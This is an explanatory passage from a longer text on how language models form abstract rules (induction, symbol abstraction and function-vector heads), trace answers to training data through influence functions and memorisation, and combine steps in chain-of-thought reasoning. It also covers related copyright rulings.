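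Induction heads take longer to form when the relevant tokens are far apart in a long prompt. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer and found that the training time needed grows with the square of the prompt's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

### From repeated tokens to abstract rules

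Copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence won't complete every pattern. After the groups "dax wug dax" and "mip tol mip", the unfinished group "ner fep" should end with "ner", because the third word of each group repeats the first. But "fep" has not appeared before, so an induction head has no earlier occurrence to match.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) propose that language models solve such problems in three stages. In the early layers, what they call symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each group. At the second "dax", such a head finds the matching first "dax" and mainly copies its position rather than the word itself. The second "dax" and the second "mip" therefore receive much the same mark, meaning "same as the first word". We can call this role A and the middle word's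 role B.

In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the marks from the two finished groups to predict that the next word will also have role A. Finally, retrieval heads in the later layers find "ner", the word with role A in the unfinished group, and copy it. If the earlier groups had been "dax wug wug" and "mip tol tol", the same stages would have predicted role B and produced "fep".

To find the heads responsible, Yang and colleagues ran a model on pairs of prompts such as "dax wug dax" and "wug dax dax". Both end in "dax", but the word has role A in the first and role B in the second. They copied a head's output from one run into the other and checked whether the model's answer changed from "ner" to "fep". If it did, the head was passing on the word's role and not just the word itself.

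If changing only one head's output in an experiment like this changes the answer in the predicted way, that output must influence the answer. A correlation can't show this, because a head might respond differently to the two patterns while other parts of the network produce the answer. Disabling heads instead tests whether the model can do the task without them.

Yang and colleagues' main model, Llama-3.1 70B, gave the right answer 95 per cent of the time after two examples. When they disabled the heads of each type, starting with the most influential, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead disabled randomly chosen heads or the least influential heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of the model's heads to get the same effect.

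Tests on 13 models from four families found the three types of head in all the Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 models, which solved the task almost perfectly after ten examples. The older GPT-2 models did poorly, and the evidence that they had symbol abstraction heads was weak. The three stages also appeared in tasks with letter patterns and with synonyms and antonyms, although the individual heads varied.

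The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads still contained some information about the particular words, so the roles are not perfectly abstract. But a simple classifier trained to identify the rule from these outputs was more than 98 per cent accurate on prompts with entirely different words. The heads therefore seem to represent the role in a form that carries over to new words.

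Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found that the examples in a prompt mostly strengthen a mechanism the model already has, rather than teaching it the rule. Gemma 2-2B solved 17 per cent of these ABA problems after one example and 99 per cent after ten. It used largely the same heads throughout, but the effect of some grew as much as eightfold. When Wessel copied the heads' outputs from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt, accuracy rose from 17 to 88 per cent.

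Wessel also tried prompts with no examples, such as "ner fep" alone. Nothing in such a prompt suggests a rule, and without intervention the model answered "ner" only 1 per cent of the time. Copying the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 heads from an ABA prompt raised this to 56 per cent. Copying them from an ABB prompt made the model favour "fep" instead. The model therefore had the means to apply either rule before it saw any examples, and the copied activity determined which one it used.

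### Moving a task between prompts

Researchers can also extract the network's representation of a whole task from one set of prompts and add it while the network processes another. Todd, Li and colleagues did this for more than 40 simple tasks, including finding antonyms and translating words into French, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023).

For antonyms, they gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, prompts containing pairs such as "hot" and "cold", followed by a new word. They recorded each attention head's average output at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the pairs no longer had anything in common, and inserted the recorded averages one head at a time. Heads that made the correct answer more likely were evidently carrying information about the task. The researchers repeated this for many tasks and kept the ten most influential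 of the model's 448 heads. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task:

function vector = average output of head 1 + … + average output of head 10

They added this vector to the internal vector at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network. The new prompt could be a single word, with no examples or instructions. Across six tasks, GPT-J's success rate rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent. For Llama 2 70B, with a function vector built from 100 heads, it rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These figures cover only questions the models answered correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

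Function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word X, it usually means", GPT-J almost never continued with an antonym of X. With the antonym vector added, it gave one 68 per cent of the time.

A function vector starts a computation that later parts of the network must carry out. Todd and colleagues found that its effect dropped sharply when they added it in the late layers. Yang and colleagues found that the heads that produce function vectors were largely the same as their symbolic induction heads, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two measures.

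Wessel tested this link by intervention. A function vector for the ABA rule raised Gemma 2-2B's accuracy on prompts without examples from 1 to 86 per cent, but only to 13 per cent with the retrieval heads off. The model therefore still needed those heads to turn the rule into a word. With the symbolic induction heads off instead, accuracy was 65 per cent for ABA and stayed at 89 per cent for ABB, so the vector could replace these heads partly for ABA and completely for ABB. Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to get the full effect, which may have pushed the model into states it doesn't normally reach. But random vectors of the same size left accuracy at 0.5 per cent, so a large disturbance alone can't explain the result.

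Finding the right heads normally takes a long search. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) proposes a simpler method, which ranks heads by how much their output on a task differs from their average output on ordinary text. The position in the prompt matters too. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), researchers could extract effective function vectors mostly at the colon just before each answer. They couldn't get function vectors to work on Gemma 3 models.

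### Concepts shared across languages and topics

Anthropic's circuit-tracing research suggests that models use much of the same processing for a concept such as "opposite" in different languages. Sharing this processing would let a model apply what it learned in one language to another, and would take less capacity than learning the concept separately in each. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They examined features, which are patterns of activity in the model that a second network learns to identify. Many of the same features represented smallness and opposites in all three languages, while others indicated which language to answer in. When the researchers suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms, the model gave a word meaning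 "little" in the language of the prompt.

The function vector for a task can depend on how the task is presented. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson studied seven relations, such as antonym and cause-and-effect, in four models (*Causality ≠ Invariance*, 2026). They presented each relation through open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Function vectors for the same relation were almost entirely different when they came from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, so the vectors encoded the format of the question as well as the relation.

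Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the language or format. They found such heads and summed their outputs to make "concept vectors". But most of these heads were not among those with the greatest influence on the answers. The top 20 heads by similarity and the top 20 by influence had at most four in common in any model, and none in Llama 3.1 70B. A researcher who relied on similarity alone would have found a real abstraction but wrongly concluded that it was the main source of the model's answers.

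Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as responding to mixtures of apparently unrelated inputs, which is one reason researchers turned to learned features. Recent work has revived interest in neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that tracing a computation through neurons requires no more parts than tracing it through learned features.

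Some neurons that appear to mix unrelated topics make sense once researchers examine what they add to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, since the program is called John the Ripper. The topics share this neuron because the answers share a name, so a shared neuron does not always reflect a deeper similarity. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

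Other neurons seem to start by detecting a spelling and later respond to a meaning. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes one that began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves, and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. These figures are preliminary and, as Cammarata says, depend on how much weak activity is included and on what counts as one job.

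### Shortcuts and competing tasks

A network forms abstract roles only if its training data makes them useful. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026), small networks learned ABA and ABB patterns from scratch. Li and Webb tested for abstract roles by changing the internal representation of the third word from its average under one rule to its average under the other, without changing the word itself. They measured how often the network's answer switched to match the new rule.

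When any word could take either role, the network's answer switched 98 per cent of the time. In another version of the training data, half the words appeared only in role A and half only in role B. A network can then use a shortcut instead of comparing the words. If "dax" has always had role A, a group ending in "dax" must follow the ABA rule. With this training data, the answers hardly ever switched, although the networks solved new problems of the same kind almost perfectly. Li and Webb then exchanged the roles of the two sets of words. Networks trained with a vocabulary of only 100 words failed, because their shortcut now led to the wrong answer, but those trained with larger vocabularies still succeeded.

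Training on more rules also helped. With 100 words, the answer switched only 5 per cent of the time after training on two rules, but 95 per cent of the time after training on ten. Some networks with small vocabularies also developed abstract roles after much longer training, a delayed change resembling grokking. Pretraining text is far more varied than these artificial examples, but it covers some subjects narrowly. If a pattern always appears with the same few words, training does little to make a model learn the relation behind it.

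Attention was not essential. A network without any attention heads passed the same test every time, although it took about twice as many training steps to learn the task. The transformers in this study also applied the rule differently from the large models that Yang and colleagues examined. They had symbol abstraction heads, but instead of using the other two types of head, they gradually transformed the final position's vector. We therefore can't tell from correct answers alone how a model applies a rule.

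Claude 3.5 Haiku, a large model, adds numbers by combining partial rules. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that when it added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the size of the sum and another worked out its last digit, which together gave 95. The model did not use the school method of adding in columns, which works for numbers of any length. Each feature covers only some sizes or some digits, and the model gets the right answer only when the features for a given sum fit together.

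A model can also have the right mechanism for a task but use a different one. Opiełka and colleagues gave models prompts that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with a new word to complete. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the beginning of a French translation a probability of 49 per cent and "sweet" a probability of 2 per cent. Adding an antonym function vector taken from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The corresponding vector from French examples instead raised the probability of the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Concept vectors from all three sources raised the probability of "sweet", by between 35 and 54 points. The model could represent the antonym relation separately from the format, but the function vectors, which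 had more influence on its output, also encoded the format.

Wen and colleagues observed swings during pretraining between following the prompt and returning to old associations. A similar competition may cause these swings, but the researchers didn't trace the circuits involved, so this is a guess.

### How much the explanations cover

Even the best-understood circuits don't fully explain a model's behaviour. In Wessel's experiment, copying outputs from the known circuit into a one-example prompt raised accuracy to 88 per cent, compared with 99 per cent when the model was given ten real examples. The method could find only heads that behave differently under the ABA and ABB rules, and Wessel suggests that it missed some early heads that do the same work for both. These tasks also need only a one-word answer, whereas a complaint letter needs hundreds of words, each of which changes the input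 for the next.

Anthropic's circuit tracing had a wider range, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Facts are particularly hard to trace. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although the neurons generally represented related concepts. A neuron may therefore play a part even if disabling it alone has no effect.

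Even when each neuron is easy to describe, a full explanation may still be long. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are easy to describe and that only a few matter for each token. In one model, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the components selected for each token, and the prediction loss rose by 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) compared 23 models using the same limit on lost accuracy. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But because the largest model has far more neurons, it needed about twenty times as many for each token.

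Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as inspecting a model's internal activity for problems that don't appear in its written reasoning.

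## Tracing new answers back to training texts

Researchers can look for the training texts that made a particular answer more likely, instead of taking the network apart. If the model assembles the answer from stored passages, a few texts that contain it should matter a great deal. If the model applies a general method, many texts that use the method should each matter a little, both for that answer and for other questions of the same kind.

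The direct way to measure a text's effect is to retrain the model without it and compare the answers. Doing this for each of the millions of documents used to train a large model would take too much computation. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining.

### How influence functions work

Suppose one document, x, had counted for slightly more in training. The network's weights would have ended up slightly different, shifted in a direction that lowers the loss on x. The shift stops where the loss on all the other documents begins to rise too steeply. Whether it affects a given answer depends on how sensitive that answer is to the weights that moved. In symbols,

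influence of x on the answer = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, a list with one number per weight that gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The function f is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the answer, and ∇f is its gradient.

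If a network has a single weight, and raising it lowers the loss on document x at a rate of 0.8, then ∇L(x) is −0.8. If the curvature is 4 and raising the weight increases the answer's log-probability at a rate of 0.5, the influence of x is −0.5 × ¼ × (−0.8), or 0.1. If the other documents constrained the weight more tightly, with a curvature of 40, the influence would be 0.01. A positive influence means that the document makes the answer more likely, and a negative influence means less likely. Each of N documents normally counts for 1/N of the training loss, so leaving out a document with an influence of 0.1 would lower the answer's log-probability by about 0.1/N.

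The formula describes small changes, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if developers left out a whole category of text. Its basic form also assumes that training reached the lowest possible loss. This rarely happens with large models, so researchers use an adjusted version. The Hessian is a bigger obstacle because it has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues made the method workable for large language models with an estimate called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent. The calculation also covers only the weights that belong to neurons and treats attention as fixed, so it can't detect a text's role in forming an induction head, for example.

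### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare factual questions with simple mathematical ones. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the world's tallest mountain is, and 40 mathematical ones. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. The models wrote out their working, and the researchers measured influence on the whole answer, including the working.

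Ranking all the pretraining data for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining itself, so the researchers sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, from all stages of pretraining. They also checked that the scores reflected effects on accuracy as well as probability, using fine-tuning data because it is small enough to make retraining practical. When they removed the most influential documents and retrained a 7-billion-weight model, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random.

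A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to other slope questions too. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation, even with each other. Similar wording could have produced this result, so the researchers repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. These mostly showed no correlation either. Some of the correlation seemed to come from the layout of the steps, but most of it reflected the procedure itself.

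The researchers then searched each question's 500 most influential documents for the answer. For the smaller model, they found the answers to 55 per cent of the factual questions and 7.4 per cent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, they found the answers to 30 per cent of the factual questions and none of the mathematical ones. The factual figure probably fell because the larger model's questions were more obscure, such as when the Beinecke Library opened.

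The search counted steps of a calculation even when they appeared in separate documents, which made it easier to find evidence that models look up their answers. For (7 − 4) × 7, it would have counted one document containing 7 − 4 = 3 and another containing 3 × 7 = 21. Such steps appeared in the sample for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but only in documents that were not among the most influential. So the models had probably seen many of these small sums without relying on them much.

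Documents that showed how to do the calculation ranked much higher. The slope of a line through two points is (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁). Code or mathematics showing this method appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One of these documents was a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line. StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, supplied about ten times as many of the top documents as chance would predict. Code was also unusually common among the documents that made correct working less likely, so adding code to the training data would not necessarily help.

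The study's weak point is its sample of 2.5 billion tokens, which may have missed rare documents that the models relied on. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the top documents were plainly relevant and the correlations were strong. It would also be odd if a model needed rare documents to subtract 4 from 7. With the larger model, however, the top-ranked documents accounted for a bigger share of the total influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones. This complicates their account, because a general method ought to draw on a wider range of texts. The researchers suggest that a fact may have to appear many times in training before a model retains it. They also suspect noise, since in the most extreme case the top document was irrelevant to the question.

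In a more recent experiment with reworded test questions, Spiesberger and colleagues added training texts and measured the resulting difference, which influence functions only estimate. Accuracy also rose on questions that the added texts did not cover, so the model had learned something more general than the answers. This fits the idea that models learn procedures, but a procedure can be narrow, and the gain may have come from learning how the puzzles in this particular test are written.

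Neither experiment provides much evidence about a complaint letter, which has no single correct answer. The Command R study also left out post-training. Developers now reinforce a model's own successful attempts at problems, as the K2 Team did, so a full trace of a current model's answer would have to include texts the model itself generated.

### Copying word for word

Researchers test for copying by giving a model the beginning of a training text and checking whether it continues the text exactly. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) supplied 50 tokens and had the model choose the most probable token at each step. They counted a text as memorised if the next 50 tokens all matched the original.

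Researchers trained existing models further on a million short sequences from one of six collections, in a single pass. Afterwards, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights could reproduce about one in 6,700 sequences of general web text, one in 39 of computer code and one in 22 from company emails. These figures exclude sequences that the model could already complete before the extra training.

Repetition accounts for much of this copying. Emails and chat logs contain a lot of duplicated and templated text. For the chat logs, the researchers could largely predict whether a model would memorise a sequence from how compressible it was and how many copies the collection contained. Given one memorised and one unmemorised sequence, this method ranked the memorised one higher about 95 per cent of the time.

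Models also memorised sequences with no near-duplicates. To predict which ones, Borkar and colleagues took measurements on the model before the extra training, including how much a single training step on a sequence lowered the loss on it. This is close to measuring a text's influence on itself. The 1 per cent of sequences with the highest predicted risk included between 92 and 99 per cent of the memorised web text, depending on the model, but less than a tenth of the memorised chat. When the researchers removed the riskiest sequences and trained again, memorisation fell substantially and the model remained almost as useful, so its general ability evidently did not depend on those texts.

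Larger models memorise more of their training texts. Across Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, the share of sequences memorised grew in proportion to the number of weights raised to a power between 0.39 and 0.83, depending on the collection, so a model ten times larger would memorise roughly 2.5 to 7 times as many. Memorisation and abstraction can evidently increase together, since Grosse and colleagues had found that larger models also draw on texts more abstractly connected to the answer.

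A model can produce an exact match without having stored a particular document, just as anyone who has read enough business letters can finish "please do not hesitate to" without remembering where they saw it. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini argues that storage is the only possible explanation when the matching passage is long and unusual enough. The test also misses passages that a model reproduces with a word or two changed.

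Computer code makes the problem harder, because two programmers may independently write the same short function. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight code models on 19 benchmarks by making small changes to each prompt that a person would ignore. They increased the changes step by step and recorded the largest drop in performance between consecutive steps. If a model scores 0.9, 0.88, 0.3 and 0.28, the largest drop is 0.58, which suggests that the model depended on the exact wording. Scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 show a similar overall decline, but the largest drop is only 0.2.

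StarCoder reached sensitivity scores of up to 0.8 on some benchmarks, including APPS, a collection of programming problems that was part of its training data. QwenCoder stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks. Scores also varied by task, from below 0.3 for summarising code to between 0.4 and 0.7 for writing tests. They were unexpectedly low for Defects4J and CVEFixes, two collections that researchers had suspected of leaking into training data, with CVEFixes consistently below 0.1.

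Djiré and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the models generalise from these collections, but other explanations are possible. A model that does badly on the original prompt can't do much worse on a changed one, so its score will be low however much it has memorised. The researchers acknowledge that high scores are ambiguous too, since a model may fail on a changed prompt simply because it lacks information about the subject. The method is most informative when the training data is known, as with StarCoder and APPS.

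Whether a model holds works or only patterns drawn from them matters a great deal in copyright law. Google and OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that their models contain only numbers and statistical patterns, according to Smit's *Metaphors we judge (AI) by* (2026), but the extraction evidence challenges this position. In November 2025, the court in *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* found that two versions of ChatGPT contained song lyrics in reproducible form, and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. The case concerned nine lyrics, and the court held that the EU's exception for text and data mining clearly did not apply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI appealed the following month, as the law firm MME (2026) reports, and the case is pending at the Higher Regional Court. Also in November 2025, the High Court in London reached the opposite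 conclusion when it rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI's image generator was itself an infringing copy. Getty was due to argue its appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. By then the Munich court had also ruled against the music generator Suno, in a judgment that is not yet final. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail but still holds a copy, according to the Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule. On 3 November 2026 its Advocate General, Maciej Szpunar, advised that the text and data mining exception generally does permit training, according to the Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), but his opinion does not bind the judges.

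### Why one model does both

Learning a rule lowers a model's training penalty on many different texts, but memorising a passage also lowers it whenever that passage recurs, as popular lyrics and standard email footers often do. Training therefore favours both, within the limits of the model's storage capacity.

Some memorisation may be necessary for good generalisation. Wolters Kluwer's *Memorisation in generative models and EU copyright law* uses a collection of bird photographs to explain an argument for this by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. If a type of bird appears in only one photograph, a learning algorithm can't determine whether the bird is rare or the photograph has the wrong label. If it ignores every such example, it will fail on all the rare types, which together may make up a large part of the collection. Memorising them lets it recognise the rare birds when they appear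 again, though it will also store some wrong labels.

The same could happen with complaint letters. If only one old letter asks the shop to send the refund to a neighbour, the request may reflect an uncommon but sensible arrangement, or the customer may have pasted in the wrong paragraph. A model that retains the example can use it if a similar request arrives, but it may also repeat the customer's mistake.

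Feldman's argument doesn't justify everything models store. Remembering Mrs Smith's order number would not help with anybody else's complaint. Borkar and colleagues could remove many of the texts most at risk of memorisation with almost no downside.

### Where the complaint letter came from

A researcher with influence scores for every training document might want to know where the letter about the heated plant pot came from. The model copied the opening, "I am writing to express my disappointment", word for word, but thousands of old letters contain it. Removing any one of them would hardly change the model's predictions, so each would have a score close to zero. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a phrase is original. To see how much the phrase depends on the old letters, the researcher would have to remove them as a group and retrain the model.

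The calculation of what the shop still owes may draw more on textbook exercises and accounting code than on any complaint letter. The Command R study suggests this, although nobody has traced a letter like this one. The orchids come from the customer's request, not from a training document.

Suppose the letter also gives an address for the shop's head office that was not in the prompt. If the model learned the address, some training document should contain it, and tracing should rank that document highly. If a thorough search finds no such document, the model probably made the address up. This is perhaps the most practical use of tracing, because it gives the customer a reason to check the address before posting the letter.

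Tracing can also detect copying from a particular person. If the model's letter complains that the pot "hummed like a fridge full of wasps", and Mrs Smith used the same phrase about her kettle, coincidence is unlikely. But the match would show only that the phrase was in her letter. She might have borrowed it from someone else, and the training data may no longer record who wrote what or when.

We can't use influence scores to divide up the authorship of the letter either, because some scores are negative and each document's score depends on which others are in the training data. If Mrs Smith had sent her complaint to 50 shops and all 50 copies were in the training data, each copy might have very little influence, even though the 50 together had a lot.

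## Combining learned steps into longer reasoning

To finish the letter about the plant pot, the model has to work out what the shop still owes. Suppose the pot cost £40, the shop has refunded half, and the two orchids cost £15 each. The model halves 40, doubles 15 and adds the results to get £50. Each step is familiar from training, but this arrangement may be new. Researchers use the term composition for combining learned steps or concepts in an arrangement that did not appear in training.

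Combining learned steps greatly extends what a model can do, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Five operations can form 125 sequences of three steps (5³) and 1,953,125 of nine (5⁹). Training texts can include only a tiny share of the longer sequences, but a model that can apply any operation to the result of any other doesn't need to have seen the rest.

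Neural networks used to be poor at combining learned steps. In SCAN, a test that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, a network has to translate commands into actions, so that "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. Networks that handled familiar kinds of command often failed on new combinations of the same words. Long sequences are still hard for some newer models. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two models with 7 and 8 billion weights to imitate correct answers. The models scored 78 and 69 per cent on new combinations involving "turn left", but only 18 and 12 per cent when the sequences were longer than those in training. Multi-digit multiplication became another standard example after Nouha Dziri and colleagues studied it in 2023. They found that a transformer's accuracy can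 fall as a calculation becomes more complex (recounted in He, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*).

In SCAN, the model outputs only the final list of actions. On many tasks, models do much better if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before producing the next token. Once it has written down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of its input, and the next step can start from there.

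### How errors accumulate

A longer chain also gives a model more chances to go wrong. If each step has an error rate of p, errors are independent and any error ruins the answer, then

chance of a correct answer after T steps = (1 − p)^T

With 99 per cent accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, the chance is about 90 per cent. A 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps requires about 99.99 per cent accuracy per step.

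The result depends heavily on assuming that errors at different steps are independent. If a model attempts many 100-step problems and gets 1 per cent of all the steps wrong, it could solve 99 per cent of the problems when the errors all fall in the same few, but none when each problem contains exactly one error. Errors in real reasoning are often linked. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) lists "snowball errors", early mistakes that spread and grow along the chain, among the known failures of written reasoning.

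Checking each step can also make long reasoning more reliable. Suppose a check catches nine errors in ten and never rejects a correct step, and the model redoes any rejected step. The error rate per step then falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and success over 100 steps rises from 37 to about 90 per cent. Checking only the final answer can be just as effective. If each attempt has a 37 per cent chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed about 90 per cent of the time, and a programmer with a good set of tests can identify it. Retrying helps much less if the model misinterprets the problem in the same way every time.

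External tools can remove some errors. A calculator hardly ever gets a sum wrong, and a short program can repeat an operation a million times without skipping a step. But the model still has to give the tool the right numbers.

### Short training chains and long tests

In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) measured how well a model can extend short chains of steps. They gave Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, strings of Greek letters and a list of operations to carry out in order. The five operations were reversing the string, swapping letters in fixed pairs, duplicating every letter, removing consecutive repeats, and moving the first letter to the end. For example, reversing αββ gives ββα, removing repeats then gives βα, and swapping α with β gives αβ.

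The researchers trained separate copies of the model on single operations, on chains of three, and on a mixture of chains of three and five. Each training set contained about 5,000 steps in total. Some copies learned to write out every step, including the current string and the operations still to come, while others learned to give only the final string. Liang and colleagues then tested each copy on 500 new problems of each length. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over three training runs:

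| Training chains | Written steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| 3 steps | yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| 3 and 5 steps | yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| 1 step | no | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 steps | no | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| 3 and 5 steps | no | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

A model that had never seen a chain longer than three steps solved 79 per cent of the nine-step problems with written steps and 5 per cent without them.

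Accuracy still fell faster than independent errors would predict. The model trained on single operations solved 91.8 per cent of three-step problems. A nine-step problem is three of these in a row, so if errors were independent, the model would have solved 0.918³, or about 77 per cent, but it solved only 22 per cent. The individual steps must therefore have become harder in longer problems. One likely reason is that every "duplicate" doubles the length of the string. The model had also never seen a list of nine operations.

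In another experiment, the researchers left one operation out of all the multi-step chains, so the model practised it only on its own. On nine-step problems with written steps, accuracy ranged from 67 per cent when the held-out operation was "duplicate" to 87 per cent when it was "reverse". Without written steps, accuracy was 3.4 per cent for "duplicate" and 5.5 per cent for "reverse". If the operations in the test problems were chosen at random, about half of the three-step problems would not contain the held-out operation, compared with only about 13 per cent of the nine-step ones. The nine-step results are therefore good evidence that the model could fit an operation it had practised alone into a longer chain.

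The model's average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85 to 68 per cent when its written steps no longer repeated the current string and the remaining operations. Surprisingly, corrupting up to a fifth of the steps in the training examples hardly changed the results.

Liang and colleagues also explain why chains can work when the whole problem is new. If the final answer is wrong, some step was the first to go wrong. Until then the model was working from correct intermediate results, which may be of a familiar kind even if the full sequence isn't. The chance of a wrong answer is therefore at most the sum of the model's error rates at each step, measured when it starts that step from a correct intermediate result. For nine steps with an error rate of 1 per cent each, that is at most 9 per cent, whether or not the errors are independent.

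Their theorem expresses this as a limit on the loss:

loss on the final answer ≤ (B × k / ln 2) × (loss at step 1 + … + loss at step T)

Here B is the largest possible loss on a token and k is the number of tokens in a step. The ln 2 comes from the first wrong token. Because the model ranks that token above the correct one, the correct one has a probability of at most one half, so the loss there is at least ln 2. The losses on the right-hand side are average losses for correct intermediate results, so researchers can estimate them without any complete chains. If the intermediate results differ from those in training, the bound gains an extra term for each step and may become useless.

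### The argument that chain of thought is a mirage

A similar experiment a year earlier produced almost the opposite result. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, used two operations on short strings of letters: moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and moving the first letter to the end. In that order, they turn APPL into NCCY and then CCYN. Two steps can combine these operations in four ways, since the same operation can be used twice. The researchers trained small models from scratch on three of the combinations and tested them on the fourth.

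The models got every familiar combination right, but only 0.01 per cent of the new one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from training, and that its apparent logic breaks down when the problems change. Training from scratch does not fully explain the failure, because two pretrained models that they fine-tuned on the same kind of task also did poorly. Llama3-8B solved 8.5 per cent of the new combinations and Qwen3-14B solved 0.01 per cent.

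Neither group tested why their results differed, but the training data may explain why. In one version of the experiment, the models never saw the string rotated twice during training, because a letter shift always followed an initial rotation. A model could therefore ignore the second instruction after a rotation and still get every training example right. On the test, it did the first rotation correctly every time and then nearly always gave the wrong answer. Li and Webb's networks had learned a comparable shortcut when certain words always had the same role. In the study by Liang and colleagues, each operation could follow several others, so a model had to read the list.

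Zhao and colleagues' examples also always had two steps. Their pretrained models learned this fixed length too, scoring 100 per cent on two steps and close to zero on one or three. They also trained for far longer, fine-tuning for 24,000 rounds of 128 examples, or about three million examples counting repeats, while Liang and colleagues' model saw 1,666 three-step chains three times each. Zhao and colleagues' long, narrow training may have overridden more flexible behaviour learned in pretraining.

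Replacing about 0.015 per cent of the training data with examples of the missing combination was generally enough for the model to learn it quickly. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. Another reading is that the model already had nearly everything it needed, and a few counterexamples were enough to stop it from using the shortcut.

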